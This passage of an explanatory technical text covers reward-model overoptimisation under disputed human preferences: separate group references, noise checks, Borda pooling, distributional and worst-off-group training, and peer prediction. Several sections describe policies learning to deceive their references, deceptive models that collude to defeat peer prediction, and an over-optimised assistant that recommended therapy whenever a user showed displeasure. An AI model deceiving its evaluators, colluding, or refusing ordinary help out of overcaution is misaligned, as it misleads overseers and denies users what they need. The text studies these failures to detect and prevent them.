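A developer whose reference is disputed can give each side its own score, as FIGS did with flattery and support. The procedure below combines steps from the earlier cases and is not an established protocol.

### The procedure

1. Record who gave each label, and keep each group's labels apart.
2. Train one proxy on each group's labels and another on the pooled labels, using the same model and the same number of labels each time.
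3. Optimise a policy against each proxy at several strengths.
4. Score every policy, including the starting one, under every group's reference.
5. Split one group into two random halves, train a proxy on one half's labels, and score its policies with the other half. This estimates the gap that noise alone produces.
6. Add questions whose answers no group disputes, and read some outputs from every stage.

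Two groups and four strengths give 12 optimised policies plus the starting one, and 26 average scores, not counting the noise check. The pooled proxy shouldn't get all the labels, because it would then have twice as many as each of the others and might do better for that reason alone.

Many published datasets cannot be used for the first step. Jha tried four and could use only two. Of the other two, one had a single rater per conversation, and one had combined scores that did not identify the raters.

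Questions with settled answers test the references as well as the policies. In the tax example, accountants of every school can agree on whether a cited provision exists. If a reference accepts more invented provisions as optimisation proceeds, the policy is learning to deceive it, and the rising scores it gives the policy are weak evidence of improvement. With 200 such questions, a developer would detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% about four times in five.

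### The three answers with two references

Suppose the reference in Gans's three-answer example comes from a panel of cautious accountants, who score A, B and C at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Answer C describes a lawful but aggressive tax scheme. A second panel, which wants users to hear about every lawful saving, scores the same answers at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. Best-of-n on the original proxy then gives these results:

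| n | Cautious panel | Savings panel | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.606 | 0.67 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.623 | 0.73 | 0.623 |
| 16 | 0.762 | 0.683 | 0.72 | 0.683 |
| 64 | 0.537 | 0.818 | 0.68 | 0.537 |

The cautious panel reports overoptimisation after n = 4, while the savings panel reports steady improvement. Averaging their scores obscures this disagreement, because the average drops by only about 0.06 between n = 4 and n = 64, even though the cautious panel's score falls by 0.31 and the savings panel's rises by 0.19.

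The best stopping point depends on which score is used. It is n = 4 for the cautious panel, n = 6 for the average and n = 23 for the lower of the two scores, while the savings panel would never stop. Up to n = 18, both panels score the policy above its starting level, so both would prefer it to no optimisation.

An average can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of people preferring option A in the first and 20% in the second. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall figure of 50%, but is wrong by 60 points about each group.

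### Reading a fall in the scores

| Reference scores | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fall under all references | The proxy rewards something no group wants, or every group dislikes a change of style | Go back to an earlier stage and read what changed |
| Fall under some | The groups have different standards, or the policy deceives the references that still rise | Compare the gap with noise, check the settled questions, then decide whose standard applies |
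| Fall under none | The outputs are better, or the references share an error | Check the settled questions and read the outputs |

Anthropic encountered a version of the mixed case while training an assistant on separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the policy's harmlessness score was at the extreme top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness score was still in the ordinary range. They concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Some earlier policies had recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

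### Held-out reward models and the noise gap

The half-split check comes from the same paper. Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons into a training half and a test half and fitted a separate reward model to each. They optimised policies against the training model and scored them with both. The scores agreed closely at first, but the test model's scores later fell below the training model's. They found that larger reward models were more robust, using policies and test models of seven sizes each, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

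This design mainly detects *overfitting*, where a model learns accidents of its own training sample. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert distinguishes this from overoptimisation, which is a fault in what the score measures and can occur even if the score generalises perfectly to new data. Any mistake the whole group makes will appear in both halves. Bai and colleagues warned that the two models might fail in the same way.

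A developer can measure noise by splitting one crowd's labels in half, because both halves should reflect the same standards. Suppose a policy scores 2.0 on a proxy trained on one half, 1.6 on a model of the other half and 0.9 on a model of the experts. Noise then accounts for about 0.4 points of the 1.1-point gap between the proxy and the experts, and the remaining 0.7 may reflect different standards. The models need a common scale and equal numbers of labels. The developer should also keep each annotator's labels in the same half, since otherwise one busy annotator's quirks could appear in both halves and look like a shared standard.

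A large noise gap may mean there is little to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels come from people who have no underlying preference about the answers. If most labels are like that, two halves of one group will differ about as much as two rival groups.

Later experiments, including those by Liu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, used a separate, stronger judge instead of a second half. Such a judge can catch mistakes that all the annotators made, but it also makes its own.

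### Pooled labels as an election

A developer who pools the labels has already chosen a way to settle the dispute. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of winning a comparison with another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

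*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each person compares every pair of colours, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore gets the highest score, although a majority prefers blue to both alternatives. Without the comparisons involving green, blue would have won by three votes to two.

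Under Borda, a majority can also outvote a minority with a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information makes 20% of users 10 points better off and the rest 1 point worse off. The average gain is 1.2 points, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out.

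People who know the rule can exploit it. If the three supporters of blue falsely rank red last, blue still wins 6 comparisons, but red wins only 4 and green 5, so blue comes first.

In the tax example, the result of pooling depends on how many people the developer hires from each panel. If the labels cover all three pairs equally, pooling favours answer A when the panels are the same size and answer C when the savings panel supplies more than 57% of the labels.

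Stronger optimisation makes the pooled verdict matter more. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that as developers relax the KL limit, the policy comes to give only the Borda winner. The paper also limits the damage. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the best answer's average utility is at most

[β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)]²

times that of the Borda winner, where β measures how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. The limit is 1.17 at β = 1 and 6.4 at β = 5. When people choose almost without hesitation, their labels reveal little about how much they care.

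### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which a reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. Either version can be used to calculate r², a warning measure that gives the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from *hidden context*, which is anything that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was.

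On Anthropic's data, the mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both combined. A developer can likewise compare the r² for each rival group's labels with the r² for the pooled labels. A sharp fall after pooling suggests that the groups apply different standards.

The researchers then tested whether penalising a wide spread would help against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The table covers models trained on the combined labels.

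| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, with penalty | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, with penalty | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the penalty, both new models did worse than the standard one. These figures describe the reward models' choices, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained with them.

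A penalty for disagreement can also select an option that no panel prefers. In the tax example, A has an average of 0.75 across the two panels and a standard deviation of 0.15, while both panels give B 0.6. If the developer subtracts 1.5 standard deviations, A drops to 0.525 and B wins, although the cautious panel prefers A and the savings panel is indifferent. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly reduces rewards during training where annotations vary, so it may carry the same risk.

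#### Fixing the scale and finding separate camps

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons alone cannot determine the mean and variance. For example, a 1-point lead with a combined standard deviation of 4 predicts the same 60–40 split as a 0.25-point lead with a combined standard deviation of 1. Because people compare only answers to the same prompt, the scale could also differ from prompt to prompt.

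Their solution is to ask people whether each answer exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7 out of 10. If 84% of people place an answer above 4 and 50% place it above 7, a normal distribution that fits their ratings must have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 3. If the figures are 98% and 16%, the mean is about 6 and the standard deviation about 1.

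The method improved both reinforcement learning and best-of-n on four datasets with divided opinions, including MultiPref. However, the threshold labels came from other reward models or LLM judges, so the estimated spread depends partly on another judge. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the related problem of when data can show whether a split reflects lasting differences between people or only the effect of forcing them to choose.

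A mean and a variance still can't show that raters have split into two opposed camps. If half the raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5, a normal curve fitted to their scores peaks at 3, which nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that turns random noise into possible scores, so that many samples can form several peaks. On answers with repeated human ratings, the model produced more separate peaks as disagreement increased. Policies trained with it also performed better.

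Separate peaks do not prove a dispute over principle. When only comparisons were available, the researchers gave winners and losers fixed target scores on opposite sides of zero. An answer that wins some comparisons and loses others therefore gets targets on both sides of zero, even if the raters were inconsistent only through carelessness.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the groups' rewards separate. At each stage of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. If the developer doesn't know the groups, an algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on its assigned annotators' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

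In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained policy to the starting model. The second figure in each cell is for the group that is the minority in the last column.

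| Pair of groups | Worst-off training | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Training on preferences pooled ten to one left every minority worse off than the starting model did. Training for the worst-off group avoided this without visibly hurting the majority. The test had only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. GPT-4 supplied both the preferences and the final verdicts, and real groups may be less distinct than simulated ones.

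#### Strict markers and extreme groups

A worst-off rule can let whichever group gives the lowest scores determine the result. If the savings panel marked every answer 0.2 points lower without changing its preferences, the best n under this rule would move from 23 to 48. Measuring each panel's gain from its own starting score removes this effect and gives n = 11, but a panel could still increase its influence by using a narrower range of marks.

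An extreme group is a harder problem. Suppose a third panel scores B at 0.3 and each of the other two answers at 0.1. That panel is the worst off whichever answer is chosen, so the rule selects B, however few members the panel has. The other two panels both score B at 0.6, but they score A at 0.9 and 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

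A developer can limit this power by combining the two aims. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives weight χ to the worst-off group and 1 − χ to the average. On the original two panels' scores, χ = 0 selects n = 6 and any χ of 0.25 or more selects n = 23, so a modest weight can select the same n as the full worst-off rule.

More recent work offers other compromises. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) reports a training method that kept rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour all high as their weights varied. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares rules that maximise average welfare, limit harm or give people no reason to misreport their preferences. Its main example of the last kind picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. With two equal panels, this rule would return A and C half the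 time each, for average scores of 0.65 and 0.75. The lower of those is below the 0.71 available at n = 23, so in this case removing the incentive to misreport means accepting a lower score.

### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* uses no reference verdicts at all. It rewards an answer for helping a separate model, called the expert, to predict what other models will answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, calculate the score as

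log(probability of the other answer after reading this one) − log(probability before)

The score is log 3, or 1.10, if the expert's probability rises from 20% to 60%, and −0.69 if it falls from 20% to 10%. Agreement alone adds little to the score. When every model answers "it depends", the expert can predict that answer, so reading it adds almost nothing.

Under the theory, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no model gains by lying while the others are honest. It is also the equilibrium with the highest expected payoff. The basic theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem allows different beliefs but needs a large pool of models and experts drawn from the same population.

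In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, then retrained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

Small experts were often better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answers it reads because it can't work out the truth alone, so a misleading answer does more damage. Peer prediction also identified the policy that Wen and colleagues had trained on the reading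 task.

Peer prediction is a poor substitute for a judge that can do the task. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, its scores had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary judge of that size. Its best correlation was 0.19, with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert.

Peer prediction also works worst in subjects where people are most likely to dispute the reference. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities. The method rewards informative answers, which can help when raters cannot check the facts, but it doesn't show whether cautious or savings-minded accountants have the better standard.

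Deceptive models can defeat the method if enough of them take part. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. The method worked better with a 360-million-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues leave guarantees against collusion to future work.

### Choosing the references

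Someone still has to decide which groups get a reference. Separate scores don't remove the power to choose, but they make the choice visible, because a critic can add a group and rerun the scoring. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found that only 29 met their requirement to specify both what the model should do about disagreement and whose measured judgements define success.

Adding groups until everyone is satisfied won't work either. If a developer divides 1,000 raters into 20 equal groups, the standard error of a 50% approval rate grows from 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample to 7.1 for each group. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level also have a 64% chance of showing a significant fall in at least one group when nothing has changed. The developer should therefore name the groups and the size of fall that matters before seeing any results. The GPT-4o dispute suggests including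 people who are affected by the answers but never rate them, such as the other person in a quarrel.

Rival groups can share an error, as Zhou's judges from three companies did. If neither panel has time to look up citations, both may accept an invented provision, and a third panel working under the same time limit probably would too. At least one check should therefore use a different method, such as having a program look up every citation.
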